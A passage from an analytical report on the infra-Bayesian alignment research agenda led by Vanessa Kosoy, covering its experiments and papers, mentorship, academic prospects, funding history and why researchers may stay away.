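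Their agent keeps a list of candidate policies, some of which choose between actions at random. Each round, it calculates the lower expectation of every policy, follows the best one and updates its beliefs from what it observes. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, so it can include a predictor that responds to how the agent chooses.

Aryal and colleagues first tested worst-case behaviour with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 gives the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets new probabilities within these ranges before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one.

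The infra-Bayesian agent compares each arm's lowest value, 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and always pulls arm 2. The paper measures its regret against the arm that was actually better. This regret is highest, at 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 per round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

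Each classical agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Only one of the four extremes, 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed combinations equally likely would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of needing only the ranges, without a prior that nobody has grounds to choose. It learns nothing in this test and would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying better, because a hostile process could be luring it to arm 1.

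For Newcomb's problem, the group put $1 in a transparent box. An opaque box contained $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, then

- taking only the opaque box is worth 10α dollars on average, and
- taking both boxes is worth 1 + 10(1 − α) dollars.

Taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes are worth the same when the predictor's accuracy, α, is 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking only the opaque box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. With a predictor that guesses at random, they are worth $5 and $6 respectively. In the simulations, which were averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took only the opaque box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

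The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tests how it decides, not whether it can learn that it faces a predictor. It does better here than an agent using causal decision theory, which takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already inside them. An agent using evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, also takes only the opaque box, but Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason and would fail in similar problems.

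The agent did have something to learn in the trap experiment. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally loses 1,000. The published figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the loss on each pull. With those values, a pull of the trapped arm earns 0.4 more in ordinary rewards than a pull of the other arm, on average, but loses 10 to the trap, for a net loss of 9.6.

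On this reading, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds is the regret from a single pull of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent that assigned only a 1% probability to being in a risky world had a median regret of 609.6, or about 63 pulls. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. It probably kept choosing the trapped arm until the first catastrophe made it update its beliefs.

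The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is. If the agent assigns a 4% chance to being in a risky world, its expected loss from the trapped arm is 4% of 10, or 0.4, which cancels that arm's advantage. At any higher probability, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward would avoid the arm. When the group gave the Bayesian agent the correct probability of 99%, its reported results were the same as the infra-Bayesian agent's.

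In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, equal to the loss from pulling the poorer arm 99 times. It gave up nearly all the benefit of the better arm to avoid a danger that was almost never present. A designer would accept that much regret only if a mistaken prior were a serious possibility and the loss were severe.

All these problems are stateless, so after losing 1,000, the agent faces the same two arms again. They can't contain traps, the agenda's term for irreversible mistakes. They also can't test whether an agent plans well over several steps, which matters for almost any practical use of reinforcement learning. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses.

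Aryal and colleagues also note that the regret in their tests still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, whereas Kosoy's bandit theorems give growth of about √T. Part of the difference comes from the benchmark. In the test with ranges of probabilities, Kosoy's benchmark would be the guaranteed 0.4 per round. An agent that always pulls arm 2 meets that benchmark, so its expected regret by her definition is never above zero.

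Some of the follow-up work, which includes multi-step problems, had already begun when the paper came out. This is the only public sign that members of the group may have continued researching the subject. None is known to have a job working on the agenda, although the project ended only in May 2026.

### Why mentorship is scarce

Kosoy has little time and room for two to four people, so it makes sense that she sets high entry requirements and picks the students closest to being ready. Every student needs help with the theory, the choice of problem and the final draft, but one who can't yet prove theorems also has to learn how to do research, which takes most people several years of graduate school.

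The same policy keeps the number of newcomers low. If a quarter of Kosoy's participants stayed, which is only a guess, a programme of that size would add one person a year at most. That would still matter a great deal to a team of two or three, but nobody would join in a year when there was no funding or she was too busy to teach. The first two risks she lists in her Manifund appeal are that CORAL finds no suitable researcher and that it hires one who turns out to lack the skills.

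Rapoport's project, by contrast, split one mentor's time among fourteen participants. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months, which comes to 26 to 130 hours for a 13-week round, or roughly 2 to 9 hours per participant. His actual hours are not public, and nobody is known to have taken a job on the agenda, so there is no meaningful figure for mentor time per retained researcher. The figures for Kosoy's programmes are also incomplete, because MATS lists her weekly call but not the hours she spent reading drafts.

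A large group can work well when the task divides into parts. Several people can write code for different kinds of environment, run experiments and check one another's results, and when a program fails, there is usually some sign of where the error is. Proving a new regret bound is much harder to split among fourteen people, and a mistake may go unnoticed until someone experienced reads the proof. SPAR's format is therefore a good way to introduce more people to the theory and test it on examples, but finding people who can extend the theory probably still requires something closer to Kosoy's approach.

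There is little training to take someone from the SPAR project to PIBBSS with Kosoy. Someone who enjoyed the former but had never proved an original theorem would not meet the latter's 2026 requirements, and the course that might have helped no longer runs. A mathematics PhD would provide the training, but it takes years and usually means working under a supervisor with other interests.

Kosoy's former scholars could fill part of this gap. SPAR typically accepts mentors with about as much AI safety research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, and MATS scholars can lead projects close to their existing research. Someone who spent a few months on string machines or infra-Bayesian haggling could therefore supervise beginners on a related question without taking up Kosoy's time. There is no public record of any of them doing so.

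## Can a researcher build an academic career on it?

Since 2025, a researcher has probably been able to build an academic career on the part of infra-Bayesianism that overlaps with learning theory, though there is no public record of anyone finishing a doctorate on it. Recognised venues have published three papers by Kosoy and Appel, and an established theorist supervises Kosoy's doctorate. Before 2025, a student could have spent a whole PhD on the theory without publishing anything a hiring committee would count. Work on infra-Bayesian physicalism and the other parts closest to alignment has mostly appeared only on the forums.

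A doctoral student or postdoc needs papers in venues that other academics respect, which in learning theory include the conference COLT and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). The student also needs a supervisor who can judge the work, referees who know the subject, and jobs to apply for afterwards.

### The years of forum posts

In April 2022 Kosoy told Filan that the easiest way to follow her research was to read the Alignment Forum: "I post all of my work there, more or less." In a job advertisement the same month, *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, she asked the new researcher to write up results for academic venues, informal ones such as the Alignment Forum, or both. ALTER would rate researchers by their estimated effect on AI risk, "not according to standard academic publication metrics".

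Posting on the forum suited a theory whose definitions kept changing. Kosoy and Appel could post a result when they had it and replace a definition a few months later. They could also publish work that no single group of referees would have known how to assess, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy told Filan that she had preliminary work applying it to the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The people most likely to care about the work were already reading the forum.

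Despite these advantages, posting on a forum would have put a junior author at a disadvantage, because nobody has to check a forum post before it appears. On Kosoy's profile, the two posts that contain the proofs for physicalism have 9 points each, while the post that states the results has 114. Votes don't show who checked the proofs, but a journal would have had to find someone to check them. A hiring committee outside alignment can't easily tell whether a long forum post is correct, so it is likely to give no credit for it.

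The founding posts came out in August 2020, and the first papers in recognised venues followed in mid-2025. Kosoy could accept that delay because alignment funders supported her and judged her by other standards, but a student with a few years of university funding could not. Someone who began a doctorate when the posts came out and wrote about nothing else might have had to look for a postdoc with only forum posts to show.

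### Three papers in academic venues

Kosoy's posts about new results have changed accordingly. The main physicalism post is a long article, while her posts on the bandit thesis and the two papers that followed it are short notices that take a minute to read and link to the work.

JMLR published the bandit work in July 2025, eight months after Kosoy submitted it. She proves that regret over N rounds grows no faster than about √N when linear equations tie each arm to its credal set. The paper contributes to the literature on stochastic linear bandits, a special case of its setting, and on zero-sum games. In one example, a doctor sets a patient's doses every month. Studies have established how two of the patient's symptoms respond to treatment, apart from a few unknown numbers that differ between patients. A third symptom comes and goes for reasons nobody understands. Kosoy's algorithm learns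 the numbers and plans for the worst case on the third symptom.

Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 38th Conference on Learning Theory (PMLR, 2025). It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure developed by Dylan Foster and colleagues. The measure reflects the idea that an action with high regret is justified only if the learner gains information from it. It captures how much regret the learner could suffer among models that its actions would barely tell apart.

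With credal sets, "barely tell apart" needs a new definition. Appel and Kosoy say one hypothesis can imitate another if its credal set contains nearly everything in the other's set. A large set can therefore imitate a small one inside it, but not the reverse. Their bounds are not tight, but they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to some power less than 1.

They also improved an earlier bound by Tian and colleagues for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Over T episodes, the old bound was about H² × (SAT²)^(1/3) and the new one is about H × √(S³AT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, that threshold is 100 episodes. With 100 states instead of ten, it is a billion, so the older bound is still better for many problems of realistic size.

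Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* appeared at COLT 2026. It is about online classification, in which a learner labels items one at a time and tries to limit its mistakes. One of her examples is a messaging app that suggests emojis. The app should offer the one the user picks and leave out any that never fit the conversation.

A small example shows why this differs from the classical problem. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs and 100 hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, one input is always labeled 1, and every other input can be labeled 0 or 1.

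- A learner that saw all the allowed labels after each prediction would make at most one mistake. It could predict "0 or 1" every time until the special input came up and gave itself away.
- Kosoy's learner sees only one label. If it predicts "only 1" and then sees a 0, it has made a mistake and ruled out a single hypothesis. If it plays safe with "0 or 1", it is wrong at the special input and never finds out.

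An adversary can force 99 mistakes on this learner. In general, two numbers determine which of the paper's three growth rates applies. One is the Littlestone dimension, the field's standard measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force. The other is Kosoy's version of it for ambiguous predictions. Over N items, the best bound is constant if both numbers are finite, grows like √N if only the Littlestone dimension is finite, and grows like N if both are infinite.

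The same three rates occur in "apple tasting", an established problem in which the learner gets feedback only when it answers yes. Kosoy explains why by translating any apple-tasting problem into one of hers with the same best possible number of mistakes. A specialist who has never heard of infra-Bayesianism can see why this result is interesting.

### What a publishable problem looks like

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper asks whether the learning problem in the JMLR paper has an efficient algorithm, a question that would have suited a doctoral student. The JMLR paper bounds how much reward a learner loses, but it doesn't show that its algorithm runs in reasonable time. In a later note on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy guessed that an efficient algorithm was missing "just because nobody got around to solving it". The problem turned out to be easy in one case and intractable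 in several similar ones.

The difficult step is choosing an arm. The learner has to find the worst plausible outcome for each arm and then the arm whose worst outcome is best, which means maximising a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak deal with this in three steps, shown here for the simpler of their two algorithms:

1. They use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum over some extra variables. The whole task is then a single maximisation.
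2. They write that maximisation with nine quadratic constraints. The number stays at nine however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have.
3. They apply a 2016 theorem by Daniel Bienstock, who proved that a computer can solve such problems efficiently, to any chosen accuracy, as long as the number of constraints is fixed.

The better algorithm chooses arms in almost the same way. It works in only about log T blocks. Each block adds at most about λ to the regret, where λ is the weight of the penalty on surprising outcomes, and each round adds about 1/λ. The total is roughly λ log T + T/λ, which is √T up to logarithmic factors when λ is set to √T.

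Kosoy and Pathak show that ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case, in which the outcome is the reward and a hypothesis fixes only its average. Other researchers had already proved that regret in these bandits must grow at least as fast as √T, so no learner for the general problem can do much better.

They then changed the setting a little at a time to see where efficient learning stops.

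| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes both form balls, with linear constraints | Efficient, with regret of about √T |
| Arms form a simplex (a generalised triangle) | Efficient, because it reduces to finitely many arms and an existing algorithm applies |
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| Arms form a more general shape with flat faces | NP-hard |
| The constraints multiply arm, outcome and hypothesis together | NP-hard |

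The hard case, in which outcomes lie in a simplex, is an ordinary one. In the JMLR paper, Kosoy uses a simplex to represent any problem in which the learner sees one of finitely many outcomes, as the doctor does. A fast method that covers all such problems, however long the list of outcomes, is therefore impossible unless P = NP.

In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough.

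They end with three questions for other researchers: which further classes of hypotheses have efficient learners, what kinds of outside help besides a fast planner would make learning efficient, and whether their methods can produce fast algorithms for Appel and Kosoy's more general setting. These questions are much closer to thesis topics than most of what the group had offered before, because they build on known results and a supervisor in learning theory could judge an answer without having a view on AI alignment.

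### Supervisors, referees and citations

Kosoy has had established learning theorists as supervisors, Shai Shalev-Shwartz for her master's thesis at the Hebrew University and now Shay Moran for her doctorate at the Technion. Moran's research overlaps with hers. He and three coauthors developed a theory of "partial concept classes", in which a hypothesis may leave some inputs without a label. Kosoy and Pathak call this theory the most notable earlier work on hypotheses that only partly specify the world. Kosoy's COLT paper treats partial classes as a special case and uses a tool from that research to state the √N bound.

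A student elsewhere would need a similar supervisor, and there are a fair number of candidates. People who work on adversarial bandits, partial concept classes or robust Markov decision processes could supervise a thesis on robust bandits without having read the forum posts, but they might be less willing to supervise one on physicalism.

The three acceptances show that referees are also available for this kind of work. Some editors of the COLT proceedings work on related problems. Nika Haghtalab, who co-edited the 2025 volume, has studied adversaries that may choose only sufficiently spread-out distributions. Kosoy and Pathak point out that these distributions form a credal set. Steve Hanneke, who co-edited the 2026 volume, developed the theory of partial concept classes with Moran and two others.

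Academic audiences have also started to hear about the results. Kosoy gave a mathematics seminar at the Technion in January 2026, and the COLT 2026 *Conference Program* lists an eight-minute talk by her.

Citations are the weakest part of the record. There is no clear example yet of an outside paper that builds on the published theorems. When Aryal and colleagues review existing work on infra-Bayesianism, they cite the 2020 forum posts and Gelb's introduction, but not the JMLR or COLT papers. Academic authors do cite forum posts, then, but those citations don't count toward the papers that a hiring committee would look at.

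Some researchers are independently working on closely related problems. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a setting in which every question has several acceptable answers. The learner answers, then sees one acceptable answer, but isn't told whether its own was acceptable. A single observation may not rule out any hypothesis. If one hypothesis always answers 0 and another always answers 1, seeing a 0 doesn't refute the second, because both answers might be acceptable. Shao and colleagues therefore track which groups of hypotheses remain possible, rather than which individual hypotheses do.

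Kosoy's paper had been public for about seven months by then, but they don't mention it in their discussion of related work. The settings differ in that Kosoy's learner predicts a set of labels and is wrong if the set includes a label that the truth rules out. The omission may be an oversight, or they may have judged the connection too loose.

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) also lets a question have several right answers, and derives bounds for three kinds of feedback. Kosoy and Pathak describe their framework as close in spirit to robust bandits. For a student, this is encouraging evidence that other theorists are interested in the subject, but it also means competing with larger, better-known groups.

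The lack of citations is weak evidence that researchers are uninterested, because the oldest of the three papers was published only about a year and a half ago. But a student applying for jobs in the next few years would have to explain the subject to most of the people reading the application.

### The academic job market

CORAL is the only organisation known to employ people mainly to work on this agenda, and it has had two or three posts at a time. Anyone else who wants to be paid to research infra-Bayesianism would have to get a general job in learning theory and do well enough there to choose their own topics.

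Senior academics already have academic careers, so a job outside a university has little to offer them. In the comments on Kosoy's 2022 advertisement, one reader doubted that theorists with tenure, higher pay and excellent graduate students would leave for it. The advertised job offered nothing like tenure. When asked how long it would last, Kosoy joked that it would continue until someone solved alignment or "the AI apocalypse" arrived, then said it could also end if either side was dissatisfied or the money ran out.

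Readers suggested better options than asking tenured people to resign, such as part-time work or an endowment that would get a professor's laboratory working on the problems. At the least, Kosoy could ask the professor to recommend current and former students. These ideas make more sense now than in 2022 because a professor can give a student an open problem from the robust bandits papers and expect a publishable result. That would have been much harder to promise with a problem from the forum posts.

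Junior researchers have less to give up by working on infra-Bayesianism, but they put more of their future career at risk. A postdoc who spends two years at CORAL needs to be able to return to the academic job market if the funding ends, and papers at COLT or in JMLR make that possible. The SPAR group's workshop paper has fourteen joint first authors, so it would help each of them much less than a paper with one or two authors would.

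### Would academic students stay with the alignment questions?

On a hopeful reading, infra-Bayesianism is becoming a normal research topic. Students could find supervisors, publish and get jobs, and some would go on to work on alignment. The best evidence for this is Pathak, who had published in learning theory before he joined CORAL.

But students might come for the learning theory and never move on to alignment. The introductions to the three accepted papers support this worry, because none of them mentions AI alignment. They motivate the mathematics with examples about traffic lights, household robots, share prices and emojis. On LessWrong, Kosoy tied *Ambiguous Online Learning* to the wider agenda by calling it her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory", but someone who came across the paper at COLT would have had little reason to guess the connection.

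Kosoy can keep the mathematics tied to alignment because she wrote the agenda and chooses problems that serve it. A student with another supervisor would get a publication from a sharper mistake bound, but might get nothing for months spent deciding whether a definition captures what people want from an aligned agent, even if that work mattered more to the agenda. Neighbouring groups have also left enough open questions about acceptable answers and partial feedback for several doctorates.

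Kosoy and Pathak's October paper instead opens with the danger of a superintelligence whose goals conflict with those of humans, and its abstract presents the results as a small step towards solving alignment. This version names no conference or journal, so it is too early to know how referees will respond.

AI may also change what a young theorist gets credit for. If models can routinely strengthen theorems, as GPT-6 Astra did for Kosoy and Pathak, publishing improved bounds will be weaker evidence of a researcher's ability, and choosing problems well will matter more. That could help students who understand why the agenda needs a result, though hiring committees may take years to adjust.

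On balance, academic growth would be worthwhile even if some students moved to ordinary learning theory, because infra-Bayesianism currently has very few expert readers outside Kosoy's group. Someone who works on robust bandits for purely mathematical reasons can still referee papers, find errors, supervise students and perhaps join the alignment work later. But the growth would be uneven, because work on regret bounds and efficient algorithms now leads to academic publications and the rest of the agenda mostly does not. A student who wanted to work on physicalism or on Kosoy's alignment protocol would still be writing mainly for the Alignment Forum.

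## Is the shortage one of money or of people?

Shortages of money and of people have each limited the number of core researchers at different times. In mid-2023 ALTER had been promised a salary for a post that nobody filled. Kosoy planned to add people in 2025 but had no money for them. By October 2026 the group had secure funding and a third researcher, so it was about as large as it had been two years earlier.

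### What each limit would look like

If money is the limit, the group has to turn away suitable applicants, cancel plans and let people go when grants end. A new grant should then lead to a new hire within months. If people are the limit, funded posts stay empty or go to researchers who don't work out, and extra money makes little difference.

The shortages of money and people are hard to separate completely. A one-year job attracts fewer people than a five-year one, so an apparent lack of candidates can come from a lack of money. The number of suitable candidates also depends on the standard they must meet. Kosoy has usually asked for original theorems, and a group that could afford to train people for longer could accept more candidates.

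The best evidence would be the number of qualified applicants for each post, but neither ALTER nor CORAL has published these figures. The public record consists of grants, hires, departures and cancelled plans.

### Who employs and pays the researchers

Four organisations have employed or supported people on the agenda.

| Organisation | Involved since | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 or earlier | Supported Kosoy and commissioned explanatory writing |
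| ALTER, in Israel | 2022 | Hired Weinstein, and has employed Kosoy since 2024 |
| US affiliate under AshGro | Second half of 2023 | Hired Szucs and later Appel |
| CORAL | Mid-2025 or earlier | Runs the present research team |

MIRI's support began well before infra-Bayesianism. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), an early Kosoy paper on estimating quantities too hard to compute exactly, acknowledges partial funding from MIRI. It also thanks Appel for finding typos, four years before the two published the founding posts. According to an April 2022 reply under *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, MIRI was offering a separate job with different duties, so two employers were recruiting at about the same time.

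David Manheim began setting up ALTER in 2021 and launched it in 2022, with Kosoy on its board. It also works on AI policy, biosecurity and a campaign to iodise Israel's salt, so its income is a poor guide to how much money goes to infra-Bayesianism. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists grants of more than 1.2 million USD. Only one, for 316,900 USD from Lightspeed Grants, is listed as being for learning theory.

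The American affiliate pays for learning-theory work outside Israel. ALTER reported in May 2024 that the affiliate had recently hired Appel, while MIRI was moving away from mathematical AI safety. CORAL, which gives a Delaware address, probably grew out of this affiliate. ALTER reported that CORAL had additional support by mid-2025.

According to ALTER's update on the second half of 2024, AshGro holds the contract with ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and ALTER is a subcontractor. The subcontract covers Kosoy's job and a little of Manheim's time. In mid-2026 Kosoy's salary still came through ALTER. This is a lot of administration for three people, but it lets one British contract pay for work in both Israel and the United States.

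### What happened to the FTX post

FTX's philanthropic fund, the FTX Future Fund, paid for ALTER's first research post through a regrant, which is a grant recommended by someone outside the fund's staff. ALTER received a separate, larger FTX grant for its own operations.

ALTER advertised the post on 19 April 2022, and a researcher had accepted an offer by 12 June. ALTER therefore found at least one mathematician it considered suitable within eight weeks. He was due to start in September or October, so he had probably worked for only a month or two when FTX collapsed in November.

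ALTER then stopped using its FTX grant and put the money in a separate account. In January 2023, ALTER reported that its bank had also barred it from receiving money from international organisations, so it had trouble collecting grants that other funders had already awarded. It later settled with FTX and returned everything it had not spent or committed, about two-thirds of the initial grant.

By mid-2023 ALTER had a promise of money from a donor lottery to replace the FTX money that had paid Weinstein. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides who chooses where all the money goes. But by then ALTER was recruiting a new researcher, and it wrote that its first hire "was not as successful as hoped".

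The collapse of FTX therefore can't fully explain why the post was empty. Months of uncertainty about pay may have made the job harder, but ALTER proposed changing how it supervised and selected researchers. Kosoy would give future researchers more guidance and hire people only once she understood their concrete plans, whereas the 2022 advertisement had described a hands-off approach.

ALTER also wanted to hire a research manager. It called the position critical but had no money for it, and thought a suitable candidate might be hard to find even with funding.

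The affiliate hired Szucs later in 2023. ALTER explained that the affiliate was managing the earlier funding for an additional researcher, so the donor lottery probably paid for at least part of his job. The search took at most about six months once the replacement money was available, which suggests suitable people were scarce but could be found.

### New grants for the same people

Around the start of 2024, ALTER reported a combined award of 339,900 USD from two grantmakers, Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 23,000 USD and Lightspeed gave the rest. At CORAL's later rate of spending, the Lightspeed money would have lasted nine to ten months.

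The next two appointments, Appel's affiliate job and Kosoy's ARIA contract, added nobody new to the field but gave existing researchers a more secure income. Without them, the group might have shrunk when MIRI changed direction, so money can matter a great deal even when it doesn't increase the number of researchers.

ALTER was short of money at the end of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nothing in its main round, which had too many applicants for the money available. ALTER had found promising safety researchers in Israel, though not necessarily learning theorists, and could not afford to support them directly.

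The clearest case of a lack of money stopping a plan is the mentorship programme that Kosoy cancelled in 2025. Szucs, by contrast, left for interests unrelated to mathematics or alignment, according to ALTER, and nothing suggests that a higher salary would have kept him. His departure brought the team back to two people just as it was receiving new support.

### The request for a third researcher

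Kosoy sought enough money on Manifund to employ a third researcher at CORAL for about a year. The money would have covered salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel. The Manifund page showed 0 USD raised, no comments and the label "Not funded".

CORAL had spent about 400,000 USD in the previous year. Kosoy named five sources:

- ARIA
- a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, a charity that hosts other projects
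- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid Kosoy directly
- MIRI, which also paid Kosoy directly.

The team had two members, or three while Szucs was there, and spent roughly 130,000 to 200,000 USD per person, including overheads and travel. Hiring another researcher at that cost would have raised the budget by a third to a half, a large increase for a group that already needed five funding sources to pay for its existing work.

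The failed appeal is some evidence that money was the limit, but it shows only that nobody gave through Manifund, and CORAL did find more money. Kosoy and Pathak thank two funders, one of which is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). It was not among the five sources, so its support probably began after the year Kosoy described. By mid-2026, ALTER reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ARIA and Open Philanthropy were funding Kosoy and her team until about the end of 2027.

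Pathak's arrival fits the idea that money was the limit. He had shown interest in Kosoy's mentorship programme in early 2025, but he appeared at CORAL only after its funding had improved. Still, no public source gives his start date or the grant that pays him. He may not have wanted a full-time job earlier, and Kosoy may have needed time to decide he was right for it.

Kosoy's list of risks can't settle the matter either. She put failed recruitment first and didn't mention running out of money. But she was answering a question on the form about what might make the project fail, and the project was to hire someone with the money she was requesting. Her answers therefore show what she thought could go wrong once she had the money.

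The AISI money may have come through the institute's Alignment Project, which ARIA also supports. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round. Assessors shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in fields that included learning theory, so more than nine in ten applicants received nothing. Many of their proposals may have been weak or only loosely related to alignment, but with so many applicants, alignment research as a whole is unlikely to have more money than willing researchers.

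### Resolution and the supply of theorists

Resolution, an alignment organisation formerly called Sequent, has far more money than CORAL. In 2026 it announced a grant of 160 million USD from Coefficient Giving for rigorous theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Of this, 108 million USD is guaranteed, about 270 times what CORAL spent in the year before its appeal. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

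The other 52 million USD depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. So even with this much money, Coefficient Giving and Resolution did not assume that enough good people would come. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but it doesn't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff.

Learning theory, at least, did attract applicants. A mathematician leaving a postdoc for AI safety wrote on a forum that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking new applications because it had too many. The hiring managers were spending their time on less developed parts of the organisation.

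If this is right, a fair number of people with some background in learning theory want to work on alignment, and a well-funded employer can reach them. It would also mean that an organisation with money and applicants can still hire slowly, because experienced people have to assess the applicants. CORAL has far fewer people to do this.

But it is weak evidence about infra-Bayesianism, and it comes from one person outside the organisation, who gave no numbers. "Too many applications" might mean thousands or a few dozen, depending on how many people were reading them, and nobody has said how many applicants could prove original theorems. Some may have applied for the salary, the computing power or the chance to work in a large team, none of which CORAL can offer on the same scale. Others may want to do learning theory for alignment but have no interest in credal sets or Kosoy's wider agenda.

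Resolution could help or hurt CORAL's recruitment. A learning theorist who might have joined CORAL now has a better-paid alternative, but someone Resolution doesn't hire may start looking for smaller groups. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which could in principle support work on infra-Bayesianism.

Such people would first need to know what CORAL does. The mathematician who described Resolution's backlog was also considering Kosoy's agenda and asked other readers what kind of mathematics it used. This mathematician had advanced training and was already looking for a job in the field, so CORAL may be missing candidates whom a clear advertisement would reach at little cost.

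A much better test would be for CORAL to advertise an open post widely, offer three years of funding at close to Resolution's pay, and publish how many applicants met Kosoy's standard. Several good candidates for the one post would show that money had been keeping people out. If the post stayed empty for a year, the shortage would be of people with both the right skills and the interest.

### What more money could buy

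At CORAL's past cost per person, another million dollars a year would pay for five to seven researchers. CORAL probably couldn't add that many soon, because Kosoy has little time to train them. It could add one or two experienced people like Pathak with relatively little strain, but a larger group would need another research supervisor. The money could pay for one, but very few people know the theory well enough to do the job.

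Longer-term funding might help as much as a larger annual budget. Someone who joined CORAL in January 2027 would have about a year before the present funding ended, and would have to spend part of it learning the theory. A three- or four-year grant would let CORAL offer a job more like a good postdoc and give Kosoy time to train someone promising but not yet ready to work alone.

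## Do capable people stay away because they doubt it will matter in time?

Some capable people have stayed away from infra-Bayesianism because they doubt its results will arrive in time. The same doubt led MIRI, which had paid for part of the work, to turn from theory to policy. But few people have publicly explained why they didn't join, and most of those who have did so before AI systems began to prove major theorems.

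### Reasons to work on something else

In her December 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy said that MIRI had spent most of its history trying to build a mathematical foundation for alignment. It then moved to public outreach and policy because it believed powerful AI was too close for anyone to finish such a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started MIRI, had said much the same about this kind of research. MIRI continued to give Kosoy some money, but young mathematicians who wanted jobs in alignment theory had one fewer employer to apply to. Beliefs about timing can therefore reduce the number of jobs as well as applicants.

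In a forum discussion of Kosoy's approach, one participant agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency. But they weren't sure anyone could complete one, and were especially sceptical that it would happen soon.

Kosoy's own plan somewhat supports this doubt. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wanted fairly good solutions to the five foundational problems before making her alignment protocol the main priority. The protocol would then progress from an informal model to a rigorous toy model, and then to a "semi-realistic" one. At first, people might be able to build the semi-realistic version only if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years to spare. In 2023 the protocol was still at the informal stage. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would come in time.

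Empirical work also gives faster feedback. Someone who trains models can choose a measure of success, run an experiment and often find out within days whether an idea helped. Some machine learning researchers argue that slow feedback makes problems far harder to solve by trial and error, and that adding mathematicians helps little if a problem doesn't suit mathematics. The first efficient algorithm for a special case of infra-Bayesianism came more than two years after Kosoy's thesis. Even Resolution, which focuses on theory, worries that urgent safety work will draw its staff away.

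A third reason, which would apply even if powerful AI were fifty years away, is that newcomers have to learn the theory before they can tell whether it is worth learning. The hesitant mathematician wrote in 2022, under Abram Demski's job advertisement, that without already knowing the theory, "it's not clear it's worth one's time". The commenter suggested offering enough money to attract people who were undecided.

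Learning the basics does not take long. Parker and Garrod's team needed 400 hours, which, split between two people, is roughly 3% of each person's working time over three years. But learning to prove original theorems takes years, so the timing objection is much stronger for a student than for an experienced learning theorist like Pathak.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy told Petillo that she expected "multiple decades" before AI posed an existential risk, and thought forecasts of ten years or less were a little extreme. Her estimate now looks much too long. Resolution, whose founders include the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2026 that superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

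Her other argument, which depends less on the date, is that if governments delay dangerous AI, they only give researchers more time, and researchers then need a way to use it. In January 2026, inviting applications to work with her at PIBBSS, she called the agenda "our last best chance" for solving the technical side of alignment. She told mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who could contribute that working on it was probably the most important thing they could do. Other research agendas seemed useful to her mostly when someone could combine them with hers.

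This is a good argument for having some people work on a lasting solution while others try to slow AI down, but a weaker one for choosing this agenda. Someone who accepts it could use the extra time on a different theory of alignment, or decide that governance comes first because the theory may never get the years it needs without a delay.

Kosoy has a more specific answer to the worry that one more person would make little difference. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her programme had many problems that people could attack in parallel. In a later review of that article, she described working on compositional languages while Appel worked on regret bounds and Szucs on rewards that the agent can't observe. She wrote that the number of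 competent researchers was still the bottleneck, because there were more open problems than people to work on them. The review supports her claim that the work divides well, at least among people who are already trained.

### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

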